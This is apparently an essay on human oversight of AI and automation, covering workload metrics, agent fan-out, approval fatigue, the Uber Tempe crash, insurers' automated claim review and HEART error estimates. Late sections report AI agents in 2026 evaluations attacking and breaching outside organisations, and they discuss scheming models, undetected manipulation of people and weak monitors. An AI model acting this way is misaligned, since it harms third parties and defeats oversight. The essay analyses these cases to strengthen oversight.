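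The best-known measure is a questionnaire from the 1980s, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In the original version, they also compare these six items in pairs, which makes 15 comparisons, and say which of the two contributed more to their workload. The score is

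workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where each r is a rating from 0 to 100 and each w is the number of comparisons that item won. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average.

The questionnaire gives one number for a whole session. Lee, Kolling and Lewis point out in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* that such ratings can't show how the load changed during the session, so a shift with one terrible half-hour might score the same as a mildly busy one. An overseer who approves everything without reading it could also truthfully report a low workload.

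Another method is to give people a second task and see how much of it they can do alongside the main one. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest mental arithmetic, reading email or a made-up phone conversation. In one experiment they describe, people driving a robot by remote control completed many more sums when the robot did more of the driving itself. The method works well in a laboratory, but in a hospital the second task could distract a doctor who is checking a dose.

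Physiological signs of workload, such as heart rate, brain activity and eye movements, can be measured without interrupting anyone. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory accuracy above 90% from combining several of them. That accuracy requires body-worn sensors and eye tracking, which few employees would welcome for a whole shift. Heart rate might also rise for reasons unrelated to workload, such as climbing stairs.

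Too much load slows people down and also makes them miss things. Working memory holds only about four items at a time, and Conklin and colleagues describe how acute stress narrows attention, so that an operator may never perceive a genuine alert that is peripheral to her current task. Too little load is also a problem. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Boredom then causes some of the same errors as overload, because the operator doesn't notice when something needs her attention.

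### 54 seconds per output

Suppose an overseer has to check 400 outputs in six hours. She has 54 seconds for each one. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, she could read about 215 words once, with no time left to compare them with anything. The clinicians who took 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note would need 30 hours to edit 400.

The average also leaves out the time she spends correcting bad outputs. If 20 of the outputs need five minutes of correction each, the corrections take 100 minutes and leave 41 seconds for each of the other 380. If a faulty update doubles the number of bad outputs to 40, she has only 27 seconds for each of the rest. A fixed quota gives her the least time per output on the days when the system makes the most errors. Whoever set the quota at 400 also roughly determined how carefully she can read, perhaps without realizing it.

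### How many AI agents one person can supervise

An AI agent can work alone for a while, so one person can look after several. Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, worked out a limit for robots, which they call fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level (the neglect time, NT) and how long a person then needs to put it right (the interaction time, IT):

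fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If an agent runs unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise at most (12 + 3) / 3 = 5 agents. Each agent takes a fifth of the person's time, so five take all of it. If the person should be busy only 70% of the time, the limit is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, or 3 agents in practice.

Three minutes may be an underestimate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each user prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, which would lower the limit to (12 + 10) / 10 = 2.2 agents. Users don't need to read every word, but someone who runs five such agents at once presumably leaves most of the output unread.

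Neglect time is uncertain too, because it depends partly on the person. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users who don't trust a robot step in sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its supervisor thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper's own model predicts that this shortfall grows as the supervisor's estimate gets less accurate. For example, if a supervisor expects an agent to work well for 12 minutes but it goes wrong after four, the supervisor will let it build on its mistake for another eight.

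The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time. In practice, two may need it at once, and one has to wait. The table shows what happens if the 12 minutes and the 3 minutes are averages and the actual times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution, the usual starting assumption in queueing theory).

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment |
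|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 |

When five agents depend on one person, each spends more time waiting for her than she then spends on it. The fifth agent adds less than half an agent's worth of work.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, put waiting time (WT) into the formula:

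fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the limit in the example drops from 5 agents to 12 / 6 + 1 = 3. To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Including these waits cut the predicted limit by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The smallest reduction, 36%, was for the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

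Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are weak evidence, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. The larger share of unnoticed problems is more interesting for AI agents. An agent that stops and asks for help creates the shorter kind of wait, which usually just delays a coding task. But if the agent carries on confidently in the wrong direction, it sends no request, and the supervisor gets no signal that its 12 minutes are over.

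### Where the 70% ceiling comes from

The 70% figure comes from a few related studies about controlling vehicles. Lee and colleagues trace it to Schmidt (1978), who modelled air traffic controllers as a queue and found that delays rose rapidly once controllers were busy 65 to 75% of the time. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, and a later drone study found a similar effect.

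Queueing theory would predict that waiting time rises steeply as a person gets busier, but without a sudden jump at 70%. In the simplest kind of queue, where tasks arrive at random, the average wait is the average length of a task multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the person is busy. For three-minute tasks, that is 3 minutes at 50%, 7 minutes at 70% and 27 minutes at 90%. The acceptable wait depends on the task. Seven minutes is too long when two aircraft are on a collision course, but it doesn't matter for most draft emails.

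Lee and colleagues' own experiment shows no sign of a threshold. In it, 28 students prevented collisions in a simplified air traffic task, and the chance of an error rose in a roughly straight line, from about 28% when students had been busy a third of the time to about 36% when they had been busy 90% of the time. However, the experimenters calculated busy time from the start of each break, so the busiest moments were also furthest from a rest, and the experiment can't separate the effect of being busy from the effect of going without a rest.

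Planning for people who read AI outputs to be busy 70% of the time would be reasonable, because it leaves room for surprises. But 70% isn't a measured limit for them, and someone who is busy 60% of the time could still do the work badly if it is too dull or difficult.

### The room, the shift and the distance

The environmental part of the ISO definition covers the conditions around the task. Conklin and colleagues describe an extreme case, a submarine crew member who would monitor a network of nearly a thousand devices while also tracking ships and planning weapons. His workload is highest when the submarine is shallow, moving often and surrounded by other vessels, which is also when a cyberattack would do the most damage. If an AI system sends him as many warnings then as it does on a quiet day, he has less time to read each one.

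Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the human reviewer's workload from data the vessel already records, such as depth and the number of nearby ships, and withholding low-value warnings when the workload is high. They describe the link between those data and the quality of human review as an untested hypothesis.

Displays affect workload because they determine what an operator has to remember and compare. The display in the submarine example puts a malicious connection in the same list as an outdated printer and a full disk. The crew can't fix the cause of some alerts at sea, and others never clear because they result from how the system was installed. A helpful display can also take up too much attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators fixated on improving the schedule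 and lost track of the drones they were already flying.

A person loses more time to an interruption than it lasts, because she then has to work out where she was. If getting back into an agent's task adds one minute to the three she spends on it, the limit falls from five agents to (12 + 4) / 4 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this part of the delay, because one can't tell from mouse clicks when somebody has understood a new problem.

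There is less evidence on shifts. People are less alert at night and near the end of a long day, but Lee and colleagues note that research on job rotation has mostly dealt with muscle strain and physical fatigue. In their own experiment, errors did not build up from one period of work to the next, even though the breaks lasted only 8 to 30 seconds. However, each trial took at most 20 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the sixth hour of a shift. Detection can get worse within half an hour of watching, so short turns at the screen seem sensible. But at each handover the next overseer has to build up her own picture of what the system is doing, as Bainbridge's plant operators did by coming in early.

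Remote supervisors are spared the noise and vibration of the vehicle, but they also lose the information these carry. They can't feel a skid, for example, and learn of it only if a sensor reports it. Estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise have ranged from 2 to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, partly because experiments mixed watching with intervening. In the paper's own experiment, 24 people each watched between three and nine simulated vehicles without intervening. Coventry University, where the research took place, concluded that supervising five vehicles keeps a person efficient without overwhelming them. Because nobody had to take over a vehicle, the safe number for a city street is probably lower than five.

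### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many warnings stop responding to them. Conklin and colleagues cite hospital figures showing that between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid and that intensive care nurses face up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes.

A 2023 report by Vectra AI said that companies' security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false alarms. By those figures, about 760 alerts a day were genuine, and a team that chose at random which alerts to examine would miss about 510 of the genuine ones. Vectra AI sells threat-detection software, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and the teams reported the figures themselves.

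Ignoring such alarms is disuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's terms, but it is not simply carelessness. A nurse who has answered 99 false alarms has good reason to think the next one is false too, and another patient may need her more. Conklin and colleagues call this inference rational, but catastrophic when the alarm is true. They also cite hospital research in which nurses responded more slowly to real events after many false alarms.

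### How users of coding agents approve, skip and interrupt

Permission requests from a coding agent burden an overseer much as alerts do. Nothing happens if she ignores an alert, but the agent waits until she answers a request, so she is likely to say yes when she is tired.

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and says that people stop paying close attention over time. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Anthropic was also introducing a feature that replaces many of the requests.

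Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Vendors could easily mistake this for growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to them.

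Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data, in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That could be a better use of their attention, since they no longer review harmless requests, but it only works while they are watching. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the beginning, so experience may not explain the difference.

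*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it asks to perform. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often give users only one alternative to reviewing these requests themselves, which is to let another AI model do it, and that users have little or no control over how that model decides.

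Some of the pressure comes from workers themselves. Ranganathan and Ye studied a US technology company of about 200 people for eight months. They reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026 that employees using generative AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. A study of one company can't show how common this is, but it suggests that workers will not automatically use the time AI saves to check its output, even where no manager has set a quota.

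### What makes an oversight job doable

Work design psychologists study how the content and organisation of a job affect the people who do it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI oversight in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave 12 people with grading experience a sample solution and 82 student answers that an AI system had already marked. The participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

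Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this frustrating and impossible to do in the time available. "You still had to read everything," one said. Participants reported feeling bored, tired or useless. One looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away from students. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying.

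In four workshops, the participants then discussed what would have helped and sketched their ideal software. Faas and colleagues found that their answers overlapped with SMART, an existing model of good work whose letters stand for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Participants wanted to know what they were responsible for, because without that they fell back on their old habit of grading. They also wanted feedback, including information about where the AI was weak and what difference their corrections made. They wanted variety to make the task less monotonous, and autonomy to choose which answers to check and when. They also wanted contact with other overseers, and several suggested time limits or reminders to take a break.

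These wishes can conflict with safety. Some participants said they would choose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, and an overseer with complete autonomy could do the same and let dangerous errors through. Three of the four groups wanted to discuss decisions with the AI as they would with a colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias. A hospital could avoid the first problem by specifying which cases an overseer must check and letting her choose the order and method.

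The 12 participants were students and young researchers aged 20 to 32 who knew the exams they were checking, and none had regularly used AI for grading. A group like this can reveal problems that a designer hadn't thought of, and the tendency to redo the AI's work appeared in all four workshops. But the group was too small to show how common any reaction is among overseers, and 20 minutes was too short to show what the job is like after a year. The workshops also don't establish that an overseer with more autonomy or variety catches more errors, because Faas and colleagues studied how people approached and experienced the task. A trial could test that by giving comparable overseers differently designed jobs with the same planted errors.

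## How organisations shape what operators do

Managers usually decide how many overseers work a shift, how many outputs each one checks, what training they get and whether they may stop the system themselves.

Suppose a doctor notices that her drafting tool keeps leaving out allergies. If she has the authority to switch it off, she can protect her patients that afternoon. If she has to report the problem to the IT department and wait, she will keep correcting drafts by hand without any extra appointment time. If nobody answered her last two reports, she may not send a third. Her training also matters, because an hour on which buttons to press would not have taught her to look for missing allergies.

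Safety culture usually means the shared values, attitudes and habits that determine how an organisation deals with risk. According to HSE, new starters quickly learn from colleagues and supervisors what counts as normal, and staff respond to cues from managers, though not always as the managers intended. If a manager asks for careful checking but praises whoever finishes first, staff will probably hurry.

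### Latent conditions and gradual drift

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how such decisions lead to accidents in *Human Error* (1990) and later work. He distinguished active failures, the mistakes of people in direct contact with a system, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which can go unnoticed for years. A latent condition can make mistakes more likely, as understaffing does, or weaken a defence that should catch them, as an unreliable alarm does. An accident happens when an active failure gets through gaps in all the defences at once. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes occasionally line up.

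One objection is that every organisation has latent conditions, as Reason accepted, even those that never have a serious accident. An investigator who looks far enough back will always find a tight budget or an outdated manual. To show that it mattered, she has to explain how it made this failure more likely.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how working practices change by describing people working in a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push staff away from economic failure, and staff avoid unacceptable workload by finding easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to move staff towards unsafe performance. For example, a team that checks AI drafts might start by reading everything, then skim the routine ones. If nothing bad happens, the manager might notice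 that the team has spare time and add more drafts, making the checks less safe without anyone deciding to do so.

Rasmussen's account is hard to test because people usually learn where the safety boundary was only when they cross it. If two organisations make the same cost cuts and only one has an accident, that one appears to have drifted and the other appears efficient. Evidence of drift would have to come from records made before the accident, such as a steady fall in the minutes spent on each draft.

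### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel of the modified Volvo to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Phone records showed that the operator's account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for nearly a third of the trip, towards the place where investigators concluded she had put her personal phone. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

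| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The driving system detected Herzberg, but it never identified her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view |
| About 2 | The last chance to stop the car in time by braking as hard as possible |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for a second |
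| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | She began to steer away |

Uber had designed the system to suppress emergency braking for that second, partly so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. If braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator instead. But by the time the system detected the emergency, nobody could have stopped the car before the point of impact. The operator could have stopped in time only if she had noticed Herzberg without the system's help.

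The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That margin is narrow, since drivers in takeover experiments needed almost 3 seconds on average after a warning.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands when they conflicted. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems and left the Volvo system on.

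### What Uber had decided about people

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, gave both tasks to one person and used the change to run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, kept two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

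The tablet made each record easier to enter, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. She also no longer had a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or, as the NTSB pointed out, reminded her of her responsibilities. She watched a television show for 39 minutes, which would have been difficult with a colleague beside her.

Adding a second person doesn't always prevent errors, though. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews in a simulated flight made about as many automation-related errors as people flying alone. A colleague may be better at preventing an obvious breach of the rules than at noticing what an honest operator misses.

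Uber had a camera pointed at the operator in every car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but the company dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

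Regular checks would have been practical. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so watching ten minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours a week. If she often used her phone as much as she did on that trip, a few of these samples would probably have shown it.

Without those checks, Uber depended on operators to report themselves or each other. An operator who reported her own phone use risked her job, and once she worked alone, no colleague was in the car to report it. This operator had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for late 2017. The reward was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she was watching the road.

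Lack of training doesn't explain the crash. The operator had completed a three-week programme, which included practice with dummies that stepped into the road, and had since travelled the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system. More training of the same kind would therefore have been a weak remedy.

Nobody at Uber's self-driving division worked only on the safety of road testing. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager, so he was responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

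### The stated cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. It named three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

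Reason's account fits much of this. The decision to use one operator was a latent condition that can be dated, and the investigators explained how it weakened the defences. But they also criticised Uber for neglecting its own drug-testing policy. That neglect may reflect the company's general attitude to rules, but it did not contribute to Herzberg's death, since the investigators found that impairment of the operator played no part in the crash.

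The evidence for Rasmussen's drift is weaker. Uber cut the crew deliberately, over a few weeks. Phone use might have spread gradually as uneventful trips accumulated, but Uber checked too rarely for anyone to know. The operator had started the show before the trip began, so boredom during that trip can't be the whole explanation. If complacency was to blame, it probably developed on earlier trips.

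When Uber resumed testing self-driving cars in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift, moved operational safety and training into an independent safety department, and let any employee request a halt to testing. At first, the cars drove only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour, so the early results were little evidence of how these measures would work on faster roads. Uber expected to finish its safety management system in about 2024, but agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020.

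### The criminal case and the "moral crumple zone"

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign legal blame, so prosecutors had to decide separately whether to bring charges. In March 2019, a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for charging Uber as a company with a crime. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no further reasons. She returned the case to prosecutors in the Phoenix area to decide whether to charge the driver, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

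Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee.

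Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's messages distracted her from the road, and the distraction would be partly a problem of job design. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. She had earlier told its investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Because of the plea, no trial tested these accounts.

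Someone in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, despite having limited control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

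One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. The legal consequences fell as Elish would predict, since the operator was convicted and the company was never charged. But Vasquez had more control than the operators in the nuclear plant, who were watching their instruments and got misleading information. She could have looked at the road, and somebody who did would probably have seen Herzberg in time. One can hold her responsible for that and still think the company escaped too lightly.

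A moral crumple zone is dangerous in practice because blaming the operator can lead an organisation to leave the conditions that contributed to an accident unchanged. If Uber had only dismissed the operator, the next one would still have worked alone in front of a camera that nobody checked.

### Seconds per claim

Managers can also limit checking through the pace of work, as a dispute about the American health insurer Cigna illustrates. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica, describes software called PxDx. It flagged claims where the diagnosis was not one that Cigna accepted for the test, and a company doctor then signed the rejections. According to internal documents, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of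 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is accurate, the doctors signed without reviewing each case individually. The figure doesn't show how many rejections were wrong, because a matching rule can give the right answer without anybody reading the file.

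The second dispute concerns a target for the length of nursing home stays. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home. Ross and Herman of the medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, a case manager who gave one patient an extra week would have had to shorten other patients' stays to meet it.

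Under a target like this, the case manager may recognise that the prediction is wrong for a frail patient and still follow it, because correcting it counts against her. An investigator might mistake this for automation bias, but training in critical thinking would not fix it. UnitedHealth has said that the tool only helps to plan care and doesn't decide coverage.

Patients or their families sued both companies in 2023. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on how often the insurer's denials were reversed on appeal. Very few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to, so the figure is weak evidence about the denials that nobody challenged.

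In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The following month, a federal judge in California let part of the Cigna case proceed. At that stage, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and ask whether they would support a legal claim, so neither ruling established how the companies had reviewed insurance claims.

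*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, found from insurers' own records that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but other policies could also have raised the rate, and a higher rate doesn't prove that the additional denials were mistaken.

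### The people around an overseer

A reviewer who never hears about appeals has little chance to learn which of her denials were wrong. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that regulators focus too narrowly on the overseer and her machine, and that oversight depends on her relationships with others, including other professionals, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect.

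This view draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who treat expertise as something people produce by working with others, rather than something they carry from job to job. A radiologist, for example, may learn what an odd shadow means by arguing about it with a colleague. If an AI system gives her a confident answer first, she may not ask the colleague. Banks expects this to become more common as professionals get used to systems that agree with them, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

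That study does not show that overseers stop consulting each other, and the essay contains an argument but no measurements. A hospital could look for the effect by counting requests for second opinions before and after it introduced a tool. Some of the earlier requests may have been unnecessary, so the hospital would also need to check whether doctors had stopped asking about difficult cases.

Overseers and developers can help each other. Overseers see where a system fails in daily use and can help correct its data or design. Developers may know about weaknesses that an overseer would take months to discover. In the example of the missing allergies, one doctor might think she had found an isolated mistake, while a developer who received the same report from thirty clinics would recognise a fault in the system.

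### Incidents at AI developers in 2026

AI developers also have to notice when their own systems go wrong, and tell the people affected. On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

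METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person looking at one a minute would need almost 1,200 hours to get through them all. Oversight on that scale has to rely on automatic alerts and on somebody being available to act on them.

The dates alone can't show which part of that arrangement failed. Perhaps no alert went off, in which case better monitoring would be needed. Or perhaps someone saw an alert but did not know whom to tell, which would call for more staff or a clearer chain of escalation. OpenAI did have the authority to stop work, because it later paused some of its training for two weeks, but the people with that authority could use it only once they knew that something had happened.

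On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which dated back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The gap of more than three months includes the time Anthropic took to notice the breaches, investigate them and tell the public, so it isn't only a delay in disclosure. Any of these stages could prolong the period in which an affected organisation doesn't know that it needs to protect itself.

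### An external review of a safety case

Developers sometimes rely on human oversight to justify using a model at all. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind assumed that staff would oversee the model at least as well as companies oversee human employees, in which case a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do severe damage.

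Six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, examined DeepMind's safety case for scheming inability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety case described oversight only in abstract terms. It did not define the roles of those overseeing the model, who could approve its actions, how quickly somebody would intervene, or how staff would escalate a problem or shut the model down. The reviewers also found no commitment to a governance structure in which somebody could veto a decision under commercial pressure.

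One objection to comparing AI systems with human employees is that ordinary oversight has failed to stop people from causing great damage, even when they weren't hiding what they did. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. These were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how easily a company would catch a deliberate saboteur. But they do contradict the claim that a person under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

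AI may also be harder to oversee than an employee, since it can produce more work than people can review. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions without being detected in 35% to 56% of cases. Barrett and colleagues add that if AI helps write the software that monitors later models, the monitoring is no longer an independent check.

The reviewers set out to find flaws in the argument, which is a reasonable way to counter a developer's bias but does not give a balanced assessment. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as exploratory research. DeepMind had acknowledged several of the weaknesses itself. It may also follow detailed oversight procedures that it did not publish, so the gap the reviewers found in the argument may not exist in the company's practice.

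Publishing the procedures would not show whether staff follow them either. In March 2018, Uber had a ban on phones, a camera in every car and a rule that operators keep their hands hovering over the wheel. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to describe their controls and provide evidence that staff apply them.

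## Estimating the chance of human error

A safety case that relies on people to catch an AI system's mistakes needs an estimate of how often those people will miss one. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem decades ago. They could estimate how often a pump would break down, but safety also depended on somebody noticing the broken pump and starting the spare. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how likely that person is to make an error. The chemical, rail and aviation industries have since adopted it.

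In most of these methods, an analyst starts with a standard error rate for a type of task and adjusts it for performance shaping factors. These are conditions, such as time pressure or poor training, that raise or lower the chance of error. The best-known early method, THERP, came from American nuclear research, and its handbook dates from 1983. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, found 72 related tools and acronyms and judged 17 potentially useful for HSE's work on major hazards.

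### The HEART method

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is one of the quickest methods to use. Jerry Williams outlined it in 1985, when he worked for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, and described it in more detail in 1986.

The analyst first matches the job to one of nine generic tasks. Each has a nominal error rate, the rate to expect in perfect conditions. For example, the rate is 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed and 0.02 for a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill.

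Next, the analyst decides which of 38 "error-producing conditions", HEART's version of performance shaping factors, are present. Each has a maximum effect, which is the largest factor by which it could multiply the error rate. The table gives some of these values from HFIDTC (2003), a British defence research centre's review of human factors methods. The examples from AI oversight are invented.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Example for an overseer of AI |
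|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation that is important but rare | 17 | A kind of error she has never seen |
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | A quota that leaves seconds per output |
| Low signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | One false sentence in a long, fluent note |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 | A tool that has seemed faultless for months |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | Nobody samples the outputs she approves |
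| Unclear allocation of responsibility | 1.6 | She and the IT department each expect the other to check |

The analyst then judges how far each condition applies, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and multiplies:

error probability = nominal rate × [(E₁ − 1)P₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1)P₂ + 1] × …

Each E is a condition's maximum effect, and each P is the proportion of that effect that applies. A condition that is absent leaves the rate unchanged, and one that applies fully multiplies it by E. If the result is above 1, the analyst records it as 1.

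### An overseer with too little time

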